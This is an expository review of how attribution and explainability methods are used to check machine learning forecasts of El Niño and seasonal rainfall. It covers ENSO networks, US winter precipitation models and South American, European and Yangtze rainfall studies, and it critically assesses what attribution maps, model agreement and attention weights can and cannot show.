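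The network was slightly more accurate than the regression at every lead time. Toms and colleagues credit this to its better choice of ocean regions, which is plausible, but the two kinds of map measure different things. A regression map shows how each point on its own varies with the land temperature, so the tropical Pacific can appear on it even if the North Pacific already supplies all the useful information. A more direct test would be to retrain the network without the North Pacific and see whether its advantage disappears.

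The North Pacific also dominated the maps of ocean temperatures measured 60 days after a warm spell, which cannot have caused it. This makes a physical interpretation harder, since the same winds may have warmed both the land and the sea. The North Pacific's growing role at 60 days before a warm spell is better evidence of a physical driver, because the ocean anomaly came first.

Toms and colleagues did not say in advance which result would have counted against the network. Since both regions were already in the literature, almost any mixture of the two would have looked reasonable. The change with lead time is a more specific result, because a network that relied on the North Pacific six months ahead and on the tropics only at the shortest lead times would have been harder to explain.

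### El Niño more than a year ahead

In 2019, Ham and colleagues published an ENSO forecasting network that many later studies use for comparison. *Explore the Ideology of Deep Learning in ENSO Forecasts* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. It uses three months of maps of SST and the heat stored in the upper ocean to forecast the Niño3.4 index up to 23 months ahead. It was trained first on simulations by 21 climate models and then on a reconstruction of the real ocean from 1871 to 1973. In tests on data from 1984 to 2017, it forecast events a year and a half ahead and outperformed eight other models, according to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union.

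Ham and colleagues explained the forecasts with heat maps, which combine the patterns in one of the network's last layers, each weighted by its contribution to the forecast. The maps highlighted early signs of El Niño in places including the South Pacific and Indian Oceans, and the researchers judged these physically reasonable. But oceanographers had already proposed early signs in the Indian Ocean, the Atlantic, the North Pacific and the tropical Pacific, so a highlighted area in almost any tropical ocean would have matched one of them.

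Gan and colleagues later tried to explain the same network from its gradients. Their first attempt gave no meaningful result because many hidden nodes were saturated, or on the flat part of their response curve, where the gradient is close to zero. They added adjustable parameters that brought the nodes out of saturation, which also improved the forecasts. They then averaged the size of the gradient at each point over many forecasts. The important area was the tropical Pacific one month ahead. It spread to the tropical Indian and Atlantic Oceans at longer leads and was scattered by 16 months. These results broadly agree with the earlier heat maps, but they come from a modified network, so they cannot confirm what the original one used.

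Gan and colleagues also tested their map by retraining the network on only the area it highlighted. If that was the right area, the forecasts should have been about as good as before. For forecasts one month ahead, the loss of skill was negligible. This was an easy test, because next month's index is usually close to this month's, so any method that highlighted the Niño3.4 region would probably have passed. The same test at 12 or 16 months would be more informative, since it is much less clear which regions matter at those leads.

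*ResoNet* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) combines local filters with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the map directly. Its only input is three months of SST anomalies. When the researchers averaged the forecasts of 20 such networks, the correlation with the observed index stayed above 0.5 for lead times up to about 18 months. Picking the networks that did best on the test data extended this to 26 months, but the researchers warn that a real forecaster could not do this.

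To explain the winter forecasts, they used Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero anomalies. Twenty networks and 40 winters gave 800 maps for each lead time. The researchers then marked the points where the scores in ten El Niño winters differed significantly from the average of all 40:

| Months ahead | Main regions marked | Mechanism that Lyu and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 9 | Equatorial Pacific | Warm water weakens the trade winds, which lets more warm water build up |
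| 12 | Central and northeastern Pacific | Warmth off North America spreads towards the equator |
| 15 | Tropical Indian Ocean | Cool water there favours westerly winds over the western Pacific |
| 18 | Pacific away from the equator, mainly in the south | Warm water below the surface moves back towards the equator |

The marked regions largely matched those where the observed SST was unusual before El Niño, and Lyu and colleagues take this as evidence that the network had learned the right regions. But part of the match comes from the formula, because Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline multiplies each point's average gradient by its anomaly. A network that had learned nothing about which regions matter, and gave every ocean point the same weight, would still match perfectly, because its attribution map would be a copy of the anomaly map and the significance test would mark the places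 where the ocean is usually abnormal before El Niño.

Further regions can appear significant by chance. Each monthly map has 1,728 points, and at the 95% level about 86 would pass the test even if El Niño winters were no different from the rest. Neighbouring points vary together, so these false results tend to form patches that look like real features. Using 20 networks does not solve this, because their attribution maps all cover the same ten El Niño winters.

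A comparison with La Niña gave a more demanding check. For forecasts made 18 months ahead, the maps highlighted the South Pacific for El Niño but the eastern equatorial Pacific for La Niña. Lyu and colleagues then examined the observations without the network. Almost every El Niño had followed a cool South Pacific, while La Niña had followed cool and warm conditions there about equally often. The observations could have contradicted the maps, although the researchers had not specified beforehand what result would count as a failure. The sample was also small, with ten El Niño and seven La Niña winters, and the maps had been made from those same winters.

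### The direction of the effect and the heat below the surface

A comparison with known physics is stricter if it checks the direction of an effect as well as its location. Chen, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Long-Range ENSO Prediction with an Explainable Deep Learning Model*, trained a network on nine ocean and atmosphere variables and averaged its signed gradients for the periods before 11 El Niño events. Eleven months before the peak, more heat in the western equatorial Pacific raised the forecast index, as the standard theory of how El Niño builds up predicts. From April, a cooler tropical North Atlantic also raised it, in agreement with earlier studies.

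The network also responded to some less familiar signals. For example, faster currents and stronger winds in part of the tropical Atlantic raised the forecast index. Chen and colleagues suggest that these could affect El Niño by moving heat across the equator or by changing the large-scale circulation. That may be right, but no attribution map can count against the network if researchers treat familiar signals as confirmation and unfamiliar ones as new insights. To treat the Atlantic signal as a discovery, they would need to find it again in data not used to identify it.

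Other recent work suggests that heat in the tropical Pacific itself, and not only distant oceans, matters for forecasts more than a year ahead. Chen and Chen (2025), in *The Predictor of Multi-year ENSO Forecasts Revealed by Deep Learning*, conclude that the uptake of heat by the tropical Pacific allows deep networks to forecast across the northern spring, when most ENSO forecasts lose skill. Groom, Bassetti and colleagues (2026), reviewing the field in *Distillation and Interpretability of Ensemble Forecasts of ENSO Phase using Entropic Learning*, cite a similar result for Ham's network, which owes much of its skill beyond one year to a pattern of heat in the top 300 metres of the tropical Pacific. A network that receives only SST, such as ResoNet, does not have this heat as an input, so its attribution maps can highlight only the traces that the heat leaves at the surface, which may lie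 elsewhere.

*Long-term prediction of ENSO with physics-guided Deep Echo State Networks* (2026) reports a more direct test with two other forecast models. When the researchers removed the volume of warm water along the equator from the inputs, skill at long leads collapsed, and adding information about other oceans did not restore it. Warm water volume alone was not enough either. Distant oceans therefore seem to matter in combination with the heat stored in the tropical Pacific, which is hard to see in an attribution map that highlights separate regions.

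Another doubt is that the networks of Ham, Lyu and Chen all learned from climate simulations, so their maps may partly describe how simulated oceans behave. Groom and colleagues avoided this problem by training a simpler model, which sorts past ocean states into clusters, on observation-based data since 1979. Their model also relied on known early signs, such as strong westerly winds near 160°E three to nine months before El Niño, so those signs are less likely to be errors inherited from climate models. However, the researchers built their maps only from models that had forecast correctly, and they say that the maps do not establish causes. They also warn that gradient-based maps can be noisy and unstable. Hui (2026) tries to reduce this weakness with a new method in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*.

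### A plausible map without skill

Forecasts of North Atlantic temperature show that a sensible attribution map can accompany a useless forecast. In 2023, oceanographers in Massachusetts trained networks on 42 runs of one climate model. Each network received a map of one variable, such as SST or saltiness, and predicted whether the North Atlantic would be unusually warm, unusually cold or neither, up to 25 years later. The researchers averaged the LRP maps of correct forecasts. For the ocean variables, the averaged maps consistently highlighted the area where the Gulf Stream and its extension meet colder northern water, which oceanographers already associated with slow changes in circulation.

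The team then subtracted the average of all 42 runs, which removes global warming and other outside influences, and trained the networks again. Beyond five to ten years ahead, accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing, but the LRP maps still highlighted much the same regions. The researchers took this as a sign that predictability comes from the same places with or without outside influences. At the longer leads, though, almost no predictability was left to explain, and an average over correct forecasts still includes lucky guesses. The team had not set a rule beforehand that a region should fade from the map once the skill was gone, and the long-range maps would have failed such a test.

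## Winter rainfall in the United States

A network that has learned to recognise El Niño may still predict its effect on rainfall incorrectly, because El Niño influences rainfall through the jet stream and a limited number of storms. The United States is a good place to look for such errors, since climate scientists have studied its winter teleconnections for decades. El Niño tends to make the South wet, while La Niña tends to make the Southwest dry and the Northwest wet. In the western states, much of a winter's rain and snow comes from a few atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air.

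### Four rainfall patterns learned from simulated winters

In *Training machine learning models on climate model output yields skillful interpretable seasonal precipitation forecasts*, Gibson, Chapman and colleagues (2021) trained four machine learning models to forecast winter rainfall in the western United States. The training data came from a large ensemble of 40 runs of the Community Earth System Model (CESM), which covered 1920 to 2005 and differed only by chance. The runs supplied about 3,400 winters for training, while the test used about 40 observed winters.

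The researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort the simulated seasons into four patterns: wet everywhere, dry everywhere, wet in the north and dry in the south, and the reverse. The models forecast which pattern a season would follow rather than the amount of rain at each place. Observed seasons fall into almost the same four patterns, and adding more patterns made the forecasts less accurate.

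The inputs described the ocean and the upper air. They included SST in the tropical Pacific, the western tropical Pacific, the Indian Ocean and the North Pacific, as well as winds and pressure patterns over the North Pacific. Another input, velocity potential, shows where air spreads out high above large areas of tropical thunderstorms. The researchers reduced each input map to the strengths of its four main patterns of variation. For some patterns, they also included values from earlier months, up to a year back.

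The four models were an ordinary neural network, an LSTM, a random forest and XGBoost. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a series of months in order. The random forest and XGBoost both use decision trees, which reach a forecast through a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. The random forest takes a vote among 5,000 separate trees. XGBoost builds its trees one after another, so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

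The researchers froze the trained models and gave them observed conditions from 1980 to 2020. Forecasts for November to January used data up to October, and forecasts for January to March used data up to December.

| | November–January | January–March |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the better machine learning models, four patterns | 40–50% | above 50% |
| Accuracy of the better models after merging the patterns into a wet or dry Southwest | 60–70% | 70–80% |
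| Share of observed seasons that were wet everywhere | 15% | 17.5% |
| Share of random forest forecasts for wet everywhere | 0% | 2.6% |

The accuracies for four patterns were better than both guessing and always naming the most common pattern. Gibson and colleagues also compared the machine learning models with seven dynamical models from the North American Multi-Model Ensemble (NMME). For November to January, two of the machine learning models did at least as well as every dynamical model. For January to March, the random forest and the neural network were among the best, but two dynamical models were competitive with them. Small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better, because there were at most 40 test seasons and each additional correct forecast raises accuracy by at least 2.5 percentage points.

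Many of the errors were in the position of the boundary between wet and dry conditions. Merging the four patterns into two removes these errors and raises the accuracy, but it also makes a random guess more likely to be correct. For November to January, the merged forecasts were no better than random guesses.

The models hardly ever predicted a winter that was wet everywhere. The random forest never did for November to January, and did only about once in four decades for January to March. About 16% of the simulated seasons, more than 500, were wet everywhere, so a lack of examples does not fully explain this. The other machine learning models also predicted this pattern poorly, and giving it more weight in training did not reliably help.

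Part of the reason may be that each forecast gives only the most likely pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that El Niño raises the chance of a winter that is wet everywhere from 16% to 30%, and the chance of one that is wet only in the south to 40%. The forecast will always be the second pattern, even though the chance of the first has nearly doubled. An attribution method that explains only the forecast pattern will then never show what raises the chance of widespread rain, so a forecaster would have to request that explanation separately.

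### What the random forest relied on

Gibson and colleagues looked more closely at the random forest's January-to-March forecasts and measured the importance of each input in three ways. They shuffled the input's values among the seasons and recorded how far the accuracy fell, noted how near the top of the trees the input appeared, and counted the trees that used it for their first split.

The main temperature pattern of the tropical Pacific, which corresponds closely to ENSO, was the most important input. Its values for every month from July to December ranked near the top. Velocity potential over the tropics and temperatures in the western tropical Pacific also ranked high, while the North Pacific and the jet stream mattered much less. This agrees with earlier research on rainfall in the western United States.

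Some agreement among the three measures is almost inevitable because all three describe the same 5,000 trees. An input near the top of many trees affects many forecasts, so shuffling it will naturally worsen the forecasts more. The researchers nevertheless take extra confidence from the agreement.

The shuffling test also used only seasons simulated by the climate model CESM. A random forest builds each tree from a random sample of seasons, so the tree can be tested on the rest. The researchers shuffled the inputs in these left-out seasons. The result shows which inputs help to forecast rainfall in CESM, but not which inputs produced the correct forecasts between 1980 and 2020.

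Inputs that vary together cause another difficulty. Conditions in the tropical Pacific are usually similar in November and December, so if the researchers shuffle one month's data, the forest can still use the other's. The test can therefore understate the importance of El Niño as a whole, and it provides little evidence about which month matters most.

The choice of inputs also limited what the analysis could find. Gibson and colleagues selected ocean regions that earlier studies had linked to western rainfall, none of them in the Atlantic. This prevented the models from using shortcuts elsewhere in the ocean, but the analysis also could not reveal an unfamiliar driver there. They also tried adding the stratosphere, the layer above most weather, which can influence North American rainfall. As they had expected, this did not improve forecast skill, because this version of CESM represents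 the stratosphere poorly and models trained only on simulations cannot learn a driver that the simulations lack.

Importance scores don't show whether an input makes a rainfall pattern more or less likely, so the researchers also drew partial dependence plots. For each plot, they set one or two inputs to the same value in all seasons, left the other inputs unchanged, and averaged the forest's probabilities for one rainfall pattern. They repeated this with different values to see whether the average probability rose or fell.

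La Niña conditions in November raised the forecast probability of a wet north and a dry south. The probability was higher still if thunderstorms had been unusually active around the Indian Ocean and Indonesia in August. La Niña conditions in October and December reinforced each other, which makes sense because a long-lasting La Niña is more likely to have its usual effects. La Niña's effect in the forecasts has the same direction as in observations, which is stronger evidence that the forecasts rely on a physical driver than the ranking alone.

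Partial dependence has the same weakness as SHAP when inputs vary together. For example, it can set November to La Niña while leaving December at El Niño, a combination that does not occur in the Pacific. The researchers therefore added accumulated local effects plots, which are made by changing an input slightly, only in seasons when it already had a similar value, and adding up the resulting changes in the forecast.

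La Niña still had the largest effect on the probability of a wet north and dry south. It also raised the probability of a winter that was dry everywhere, so the forest needed other information to distinguish the two patterns. It used temperatures in the western tropical Pacific and Indian Ocean and, to a lesser extent, the North Pacific. Earlier studies using climate models and observations had found that the western tropical Pacific can help build high pressure over the West Coast, which keeps storms away. The plots add evidence that the forest learned this link from CESM, but they cannot independently confirm that the link exists in the real atmosphere.

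Gibson and colleagues state that they interpreted only the random forest, so these results don't describe the neural network or the LSTM. Two models can be equally accurate and still rely on different inputs, and the neural network received a full year of past values for every input, while the forest received fewer. They add that most of their methods would also work on the other models. In the abstract, however, they say only that interpretability methods identified the physical processes behind the skill, so someone who reads only the abstract could easily take the study as evidence about deep networks.

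### The forecasts for early 2005 and early 2016

The researchers used LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) to explain forecasts for single seasons. LIME makes many altered copies of one season's inputs, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients serve as the attribution.

For January to March 2005, the random forest correctly predicted a dry north and a wet south. LIME attributed this prediction mostly to a weak El Niño between October and December, with smaller contributions from velocity potential in earlier months and temperatures in the western tropical Pacific.

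The forest predicted the same pattern for January to March 2016, but the opposite occurred, with a wet north and a dry south. El Niño again contributed most to the forecast. Temperatures in the western tropical Pacific and Indian Ocean counted against the predicted pattern, but with smaller weights. All the other machine learning and dynamical models in the comparison made a similar error. Later studies attributed that winter's rainfall mostly to atmospheric variations that are hard to predict.

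A forecaster could not have told from the two explanations alone which forecast would fail. Both forecasts relied mainly on El Niño, in the direction that physics suggests. If the forest had given a dry north and wet south a 50% chance, it should have been wrong half the time even if it had modeled the teleconnections perfectly. The miss alone is therefore no evidence of a fault, and the hit in 2005 is equally weak evidence that the forest was right for the right reasons.

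The forest may also have given El Niño too much weight. Some researchers have suggested that the Indian Ocean modifies El Niño's effect on North America in certain years, and in 2016 it was one of the influences that opposed El Niño's. LIME can show that the forest gave the Indian Ocean a small weight, but not what weight it should have had. Researchers would need many winters in which the two oceans had opposing effects to determine that, and the observations contain few.

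The explanations were only approximate. In these two cases, the linear formula accounted for 40 to 50% of the variation in the forest's output. Gibson and colleagues call this reasonably good, but at least half the variation remains unexplained, and a linear formula cannot represent interactions such as the one between the tropical and western Pacific. The explanation for 2016 also refers to weak El Niño conditions, although the researchers call the 2015–16 event major elsewhere in the paper. This may be because they expressed the LIME results with thresholds, and a weak El Niño can exceed the same temperature threshold as a very strong one.

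LIME is fast. Tracing a dynamical forecast back to its causes usually takes extra model runs that need a lot of computing, whereas a LIME explanation needs almost none, so forecasters could issue one with each forecast. Users could then see which conditions the forecast depends on, though not how likely it is to be right.

### A real driver with the wrong strength

El Niño and La Niña events in CESM are larger than those observed in the twentieth century. Gibson and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that machine learning models can learn such errors. A model could then rely on the right ocean region and get the sign of its effect on rainfall right, but overestimate the size of that effect.

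A network trained on simulated climate can overestimate the effect of Pacific warmth on rainfall, depending partly on how researchers scale the data. Suppose one degree of Pacific warmth adds 10 millimetres of rain in both the real and the simulated climate, but a typical Pacific anomaly is 1°C in reality and 1.3°C in the simulation. If the network receives temperatures in degrees, it can learn the correct 10 millimetres per degree despite the oversized anomalies. But researchers often divide each input by its typical size in the dataset it comes from. The network then learns that a typical anomaly adds 13 millimetres, so its forecast for a typical real anomaly is 30% too strong.

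An attribution map would hardly reveal that a model responds too strongly to the Pacific. The Pacific would be bright and have the correct sign, and if the researchers had scaled the map to its own maximum, it would look the same whether the response was 10 or 13 millimetres. Accuracy would also change little, because a model that gives the right pattern a 65% chance instead of 50% still predicts the same pattern. The error would make the model overconfident, which takes many forecasts to detect.

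A climate model can also misplace or distort the teleconnection itself, and rescaling the inputs would not correct that. The US Department of Energy's *Assessing Sources of Precipitation Predictability in E3SM with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a project description, states that climate models, including the department's E3SM, do not represent the relevant processes faithfully. It proposes to apply attribution methods to both E3SM and observation-based data and compare the teleconnections in each. Because a network can learn a climate model's errors, a difference between the two could show where E3SM goes wrong.

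Gibson and colleagues suggest two remedies for future work. The first is to train on several climate models, as Palma and colleagues did, in the hope that the models do not all make the same errors. The second is to train on simulations first and then adjust the network with observations. This is again limited by the small number of observed years, because observations are needed both to adjust the network and to test it.

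### Daily rain in the Southeast

An attribution map can also leave out El Niño when El Niño matters. In *Understanding Predictability of Daily Southeast U.S. Precipitation Using Explainable Machine Learning*, Pegion, Becker and Kirtman (2022) studied whether a day in the southeastern United States was wetter or drier than normal. Their models received ocean and atmospheric conditions from the same time as the rain, so these were not true forecasts. The researchers regard the results as an upper limit on what a forecast with these inputs could achieve.

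The researchers first summarised the climate with standard indices, including one for ENSO. They then trained 100 regressions and 100 small neural networks with different random starting weights. Both kinds of model were right about 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing because the two categories were balanced. El Niño changes the number of storms in a winter but does not determine whether one arrives on a given day, which makes the failure less surprising.

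The researchers then replaced the indices with maps of SST, tropical cloudiness (measured by the heat radiated to space), and winds and pressure patterns at two heights, six variables in all. They removed the Southeast itself from the maps. A convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in a map, was right about 70% of the time in winter and 60% in summer. Its probabilities were also reliable, unlike those of a regression with the same maps. The winter test covered 240 days from 2017 to 2019, but it contained far fewer independent cases because the atmospheric patterns behind the forecasts persisted for about three to seven days.

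Pegion and colleagues used LRP with the positive-only rule and averaged the relevance maps for correct forecasts that the network had given a probability of at least 80%. For wet winter days, relevance was highest for low pressure over the Gulf of Mexico and the winds around it, about 1.5 kilometres above the ground. This circulation carries moist air from the Gulf into the Southeast. SST had practically no relevance, even in the tropical Pacific, yet the average observed SST on the same days had an El Niño pattern.

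These results are consistent with each other if El Niño influences rainfall by changing the circulation. When the network's inputs already show low pressure over the Gulf, the temperature of the Pacific adds little information about that day's rain. A seasonal network has to rely on slower-changing conditions such as sea surface temperature (SST), because the position of low pressure on a given day in January can't be predicted in October. The winter SST patterns in this study persisted for about 190 to 440 days.

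The Pacific may also look blank partly because of how the researchers drew the map. They scaled the relevance scores so that the highest score at any point, in any of the six variables, was 1. Low pressure over the Gulf is compact, so its relevance can be concentrated in a few points with high scores. An El Niño pattern covers much of the Pacific, so its relevance could be spread over so many points that none shows up. Adding up the relevance for each variable would test this.

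The 2024 study *An Earth-System-Oriented View of the S2S Predictability of North American Weather Regimes* supports the view that the ocean influences the circulation. It examined how far ahead the continent's recurring circulation patterns can be predicted and found more predictability in autumn and winter than in other seasons, driven mainly by the ocean and sea ice, with ENSO among the sources. A complete check of a seasonal rainfall network would therefore trace both links, from the ocean to the circulation and from the circulation to the rain.

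### Agreement among networks

A more recent study from 2026, led by Antonios Mamalakis, compares several deep learning models that forecast winter rainfall across the whole country months ahead. According to the University of Virginia School of Data Science's *How AI Is Changing Climate Science*, the researchers used attribution methods to see what each model relied on. Forecasts were more skilful in the South than in the North, with some of the best results in Florida, Georgia, the Carolinas and Virginia. Nearly all the models relied mainly on information from the tropical Pacific, and the tropical Atlantic also contributed.

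An earlier analysis without a neural network found a similar geographic pattern. In *Hotspots of Predictability*, Mamalakis, AghaKouchak and colleagues (2022) used 14 indices of SST from August to October to predict rainfall from November to March. They used a copula, a function that describes how variables depend on one another separately from how each varies by itself. This let them estimate a probability distribution for rainfall at each point instead of a single value.

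The researchers divided 50 winters, from 1967–68 to 2016–17, into five blocks of ten and tested the method on each block after fitting it to the other four. Forecasts were clearly better than the long-term average in the Southwest and the Southeast, and very dry or very wet winters were more predictable than normal ones. The strongest pattern among the 14 indices resembled ENSO, and the next two lay mainly in the Atlantic.

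This supports the newer results, because a simple formula fitted to observations cannot have inherited errors from a neural network or a climate model. The two studies share a lead author, so they are not completely independent. But Sun and Hoerling (2022) found a similar contrast in official monthly rainfall forecasts for the United States, which had little or no skill in most of the country but did better along its southern edge. Southern rainfall is therefore likely to be more predictable.

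Agreement about where forecasts succeed does not show how the networks make them. For the Atlantic in particular, it would be useful to check the direction of the effect. Earlier research, summarised by Pegion and colleagues, links a warm Pacific and a cool Atlantic to more rain in North America. If a network predicted more rain when the Atlantic was warm, that would need an explanation, even if its attribution map highlighted the expected region.

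Mamalakis proposes "meta consensus" as another kind of evidence that networks have probably learned something physical, which applies "if the models agree about what they agree on and where they disagree". Ordinary consensus would mean that several networks rely on the same ocean regions. Meta consensus also requires the agreement to vary in the same way across the models, for example by being strong in some years and weak in others. According to the University of Virginia School of Data Science, agreement was highest in years with a strong El Niño or La Niña, when rainfall is also more predictable.

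This is a better test than simple agreement in one respect, because networks could agree by all highlighting the Pacific every year, regardless of the state of the ocean. Meta consensus also helps to rule out accidents of training, such as a pattern that one network learned because of its random starting weights.

Agreement among networks cannot rule out errors that they share. If each of five networks has a 20% chance of learning a false link, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five learn it is 0.2^5, or about 3 in 10,000. But if the false link comes from data that all five were trained on, then when one network learns it, at least one other probably will too. In the extreme case, either all five learn it or none does, and the chance that all five learn it is 20%.

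A false link could even produce meta consensus. If a climate model exaggerates the effect of El Niño on some region, networks trained on its output will agree most closely in strong El Niño years, because the exaggerated effect is clearest then. The attribution method may add to the agreement, since several common methods multiply each input's anomaly by some measure of the network's sensitivity to that input. A very warm Pacific therefore tends to stand out on every network's map. In a year with near-normal temperatures, the scores are small, and minor differences between networks become more visible.

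Forecast models can agree and still be wrong. In the winter of 2016, during a major El Niño, all the machine learning and dynamical models that Gibson and colleagues examined made similar wrong forecasts. The models may well have agreed for a sound physical reason, but a water manager who took their agreement as a guarantee would have planned for the wrong conditions.

Agreement is more informative when the models have less in common. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) combines explanations from a neural network, a random forest and a method that compares each case with its nearest neighbours, because the three reach their predictions in very different ways. For rainfall, the training data should differ as well. If separate networks were trained on CESM, a different climate model and observations, a link that appeared in all three would be much less likely to come from one model's error.

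The distinction matters for forecasts already in use. In November 2021, the Center for Western Weather and Water Extremes in California launched a forecast product that uses the method of Gibson and colleagues (CW3E, 2021). *Machine Learning Seasonal Precipitation Forecast for November 2025–January 2026* (Yang and DeFlorio, 2025) describes a version with the same four kinds of machine learning model and three dynamical models. Four of the seven models indicated drier than normal conditions in southern California, and six indicated near-normal rainfall in the north and centre of the state.

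The centre's forecasters consider such agreement when judging their confidence, according to Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Seasonal Outlook*. But the four machine learning models were all trained on CESM output, and one of the three dynamical models, CCSM4, is an earlier version of CESM. Agreement among these seven models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent ones. The centre also cautions, in CW3E's *Subseasonal and Seasonal (S&S) Experimental Forecasts*, that the complicated relationship between ENSO and atmospheric rivers limits the skill of its simpler statistical forecast, which mostly predicts rain brought by other kinds of weather. If the machine learning models have the same limitation, they could agree, rely on El Niño for good physical reasons, and still miss the storms that determine whether a western winter is wet.

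## Seasonal rainfall in other parts of the world

Researchers who checked forecasts of American winters knew to look for the influence of the Pacific. In many other regions, other oceans and the land also affect rainfall, so it is harder to say in advance what a correct explanation should contain. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 each use a different kind of explanation.

*An interpretable machine learning model for seasonal precipitation forecasting* (Pinheiro and Ouarda, 2025) forecasts rainfall in Ceará, a state in northeastern Brazil, with TelNet, a network that calculates a weight for each input as part of every forecast. *Exploring Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Explainable AI Methods* (Domingos, de Santiago Júnior and colleagues, 2025) applies SHAP to forecasts for South America. *Assessing seasonal climate predictability using a deep learning application* (Galván Fraile, Rodríguez-Fonseca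 and colleagues, 2026) studies European autumn rain with Integrated Gradients and the team's own software, NN4CAST. *Graph-Learned Spring SST Evolution and Land-Ocean Synergy Improve Yangtze Summer Rainfall Prediction* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear regression whose coefficients form a map.

| Study | Target | Inputs | Model | Main drivers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinheiro and Ouarda | Rainfall anomalies in Ceará | Selected climate indices, past rainfall | Neural network with built-in weights | Tropical Atlantic, then El Niño |
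| Domingos and colleagues | Total rainfall in South America | Past rainfall, air temperature, winds, location and others | LSTM | Past rainfall |
| Galván Fraile and colleagues | Rainfall anomalies in Europe, October–December | Pacific SST in the same months | Fully connected neural network | North Pacific, later also the tropical Pacific |
| Gao and colleagues | Rainfall on the middle and lower Yangtze, June–August | SST from March to May in three regions | Linear regression | Change in the tropical Pacific from April to May, Indian Ocean |

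Only the two South American studies make true forecasts with a neural network. The European example has no lead time, and the Yangtze model is not a neural network.

### Weights inside the network

More than 70% of Ceará's rain falls between March and May. It comes from the Intertropical Convergence Zone, a belt of storms near the equator whose position depends on how warm the tropical Atlantic is north of the equator compared with south of it. Few regions have more predictable seasonal rainfall. TelNet receives past rainfall and a set of climate indices, such as this Atlantic temperature contrast and the strength of El Niño, and forecasts the next six overlapping three-month seasons.

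Pinheiro and Ouarda trained TelNet on 51 years drawn at random from 1941 to 2001 and tested it on years from 2003 to 2023, repeating this 1,000 times. They compared it with five dynamical models and with ClimaX, another neural network. For March to May, forecast in February, only SEAS5 did better than TelNet, by up to 17% in error size and 4% in the probabilities. For February to April, forecast in November, TelNet outperformed all the others. Most of the dynamical models did better than TelNet in the dry season. The test period included only three unusually wet rainy seasons, so the results are weak evidence of how well TelNet forecasts them. In *Enhancing machine learning-based seasonal precipitation forecasting using CMIP6 simulations*, Pinheiro and Ouarda (2026) have since found that training on more climate simulations helps such models generalise.

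TelNet calculates its weights partway through each forecast. It turns every input into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes each vector through its own small network. Another small network takes all the original vectors together and gives each input a raw score. Softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and TelNet uses them to combine the processed vectors:

S = v₁E₁ + v₂E₂ + … + vₙEₙ

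Here Eₖ is the processed vector of input *k* and vₖ is its weight. Later layers turn S into a rainfall forecast. TelNet repeats the selection for every season ahead, so a user can see a separate set of weights for each forecast and lead time.

In the February forecasts for March to May, the Atlantic contrast tended to have the highest weight, followed by the El Niño index. This agrees with earlier research. But the average weights of the indices differed only slightly, so the order is weak evidence that TelNet relies on the Atlantic more than on El Niño.

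A weight also differs from an attribution because it describes one step of the calculation, not the effect on the forecast. Suppose the later layers only add up what they receive, and that at full weight the Atlantic vector would add 10 millimetres of rain and the El Niño vector would remove 50. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the Atlantic adds 6 millimetres and El Niño removes 20, so El Niño has more than three times the effect despite its lower weight. Because the weights are always positive, they cannot show whether an index makes the forecast wetter or drier.

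An index can change the forecast when its own weight is close to zero, because every index helps to set all the weights. Suppose the Atlantic vector adds 40 millimetres to the forecast at full weight and the El Niño vector adds nothing. In a normal year each has a weight of 0.5, and the forecast is +20 millimetres. If an El Niño then moves nearly all the weight to the Atlantic, the forecast rises to almost +40 millimetres. El Niño caused the whole increase, although its own weight fell almost to zero.

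The weight for past rainfall is even harder to interpret. From the second season ahead, the network replaces past rainfall in the selection step with its own intermediate result for the previous season. That result already mixes all the indices, so a high weight for those seasons does not necessarily mean that past rainfall matters.

TelNet's selection step comes from the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a general forecasting network that Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) tested in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*. They generated artificial data resembling electricity demand from their own formula, then applied SHAP to that formula to calculate each input's true importance. The network forecast as accurately as a standard transformer, but the weights it gave the inputs did not match their true importances, and two inputs of pure noise received some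 weight. Using SHAP to calculate the true importances puts other kinds of measure at a disadvantage. The weight on noise is more troubling, although the network may have used the noise a little.

Language researchers found a similar problem with attention weights, which control how much of each word's vector a network passes on. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) found that these weights correlated only weakly with gradient-based importance scores, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same output. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith altered the weights in trained text classifiers and concluded that the weights are a noisy guide to which inputs matter. TelNet's weights may be a similarly rough guide. Researchers could check this by calculating SHAP values for the same forecasts, which would be easy with so few inputs.

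### Total rainfall and the map of South America

Domingos and colleagues divided South America into 672 grid points and used data from 1980 to early 2020. They used five machine learning models to forecast each season's rainfall from conditions in the previous season, and tested them on the four seasons of 2019. The LSTM was among the best. Its R², the share of the variation in rainfall that the forecasts account for, ranged from 0.85 in summer to 0.93 in spring. BAM, a Brazilian dynamical model, scored between −0.04 and 0.43.

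These scores are much less impressive than they look, because the target is total rainfall in millimetres per day. The Amazon is wet and the Atacama Desert is dry every year, so a model can score well by learning the usual rainfall map for the season. Domingos and colleagues leave forecasting anomalies to future work.

The study's summer scores imply that rainfall varied across the map with a variance of nearly 9, or a typical difference of about 3 millimetres a day from the continental average. The LSTM's mean squared error was 1.28, which corresponds to a typical error of 1.1 millimetres a day. If rainfall in the summer of 2019 typically differed from its local average by that amount, a map of long-term averages would have scored just as well. The study does not include this comparison, so it does not show whether the LSTM had any skill beyond that of long-term averages.

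BAM is a poor substitute for that reference. In autumn it did worse than a single average value for the whole continent, partly because it placed heavy rain too far north. Pinheiro and Ouarda corrected the average and spread of each dynamical model's rainfall before comparing it with TelNet, so their test is fairer.

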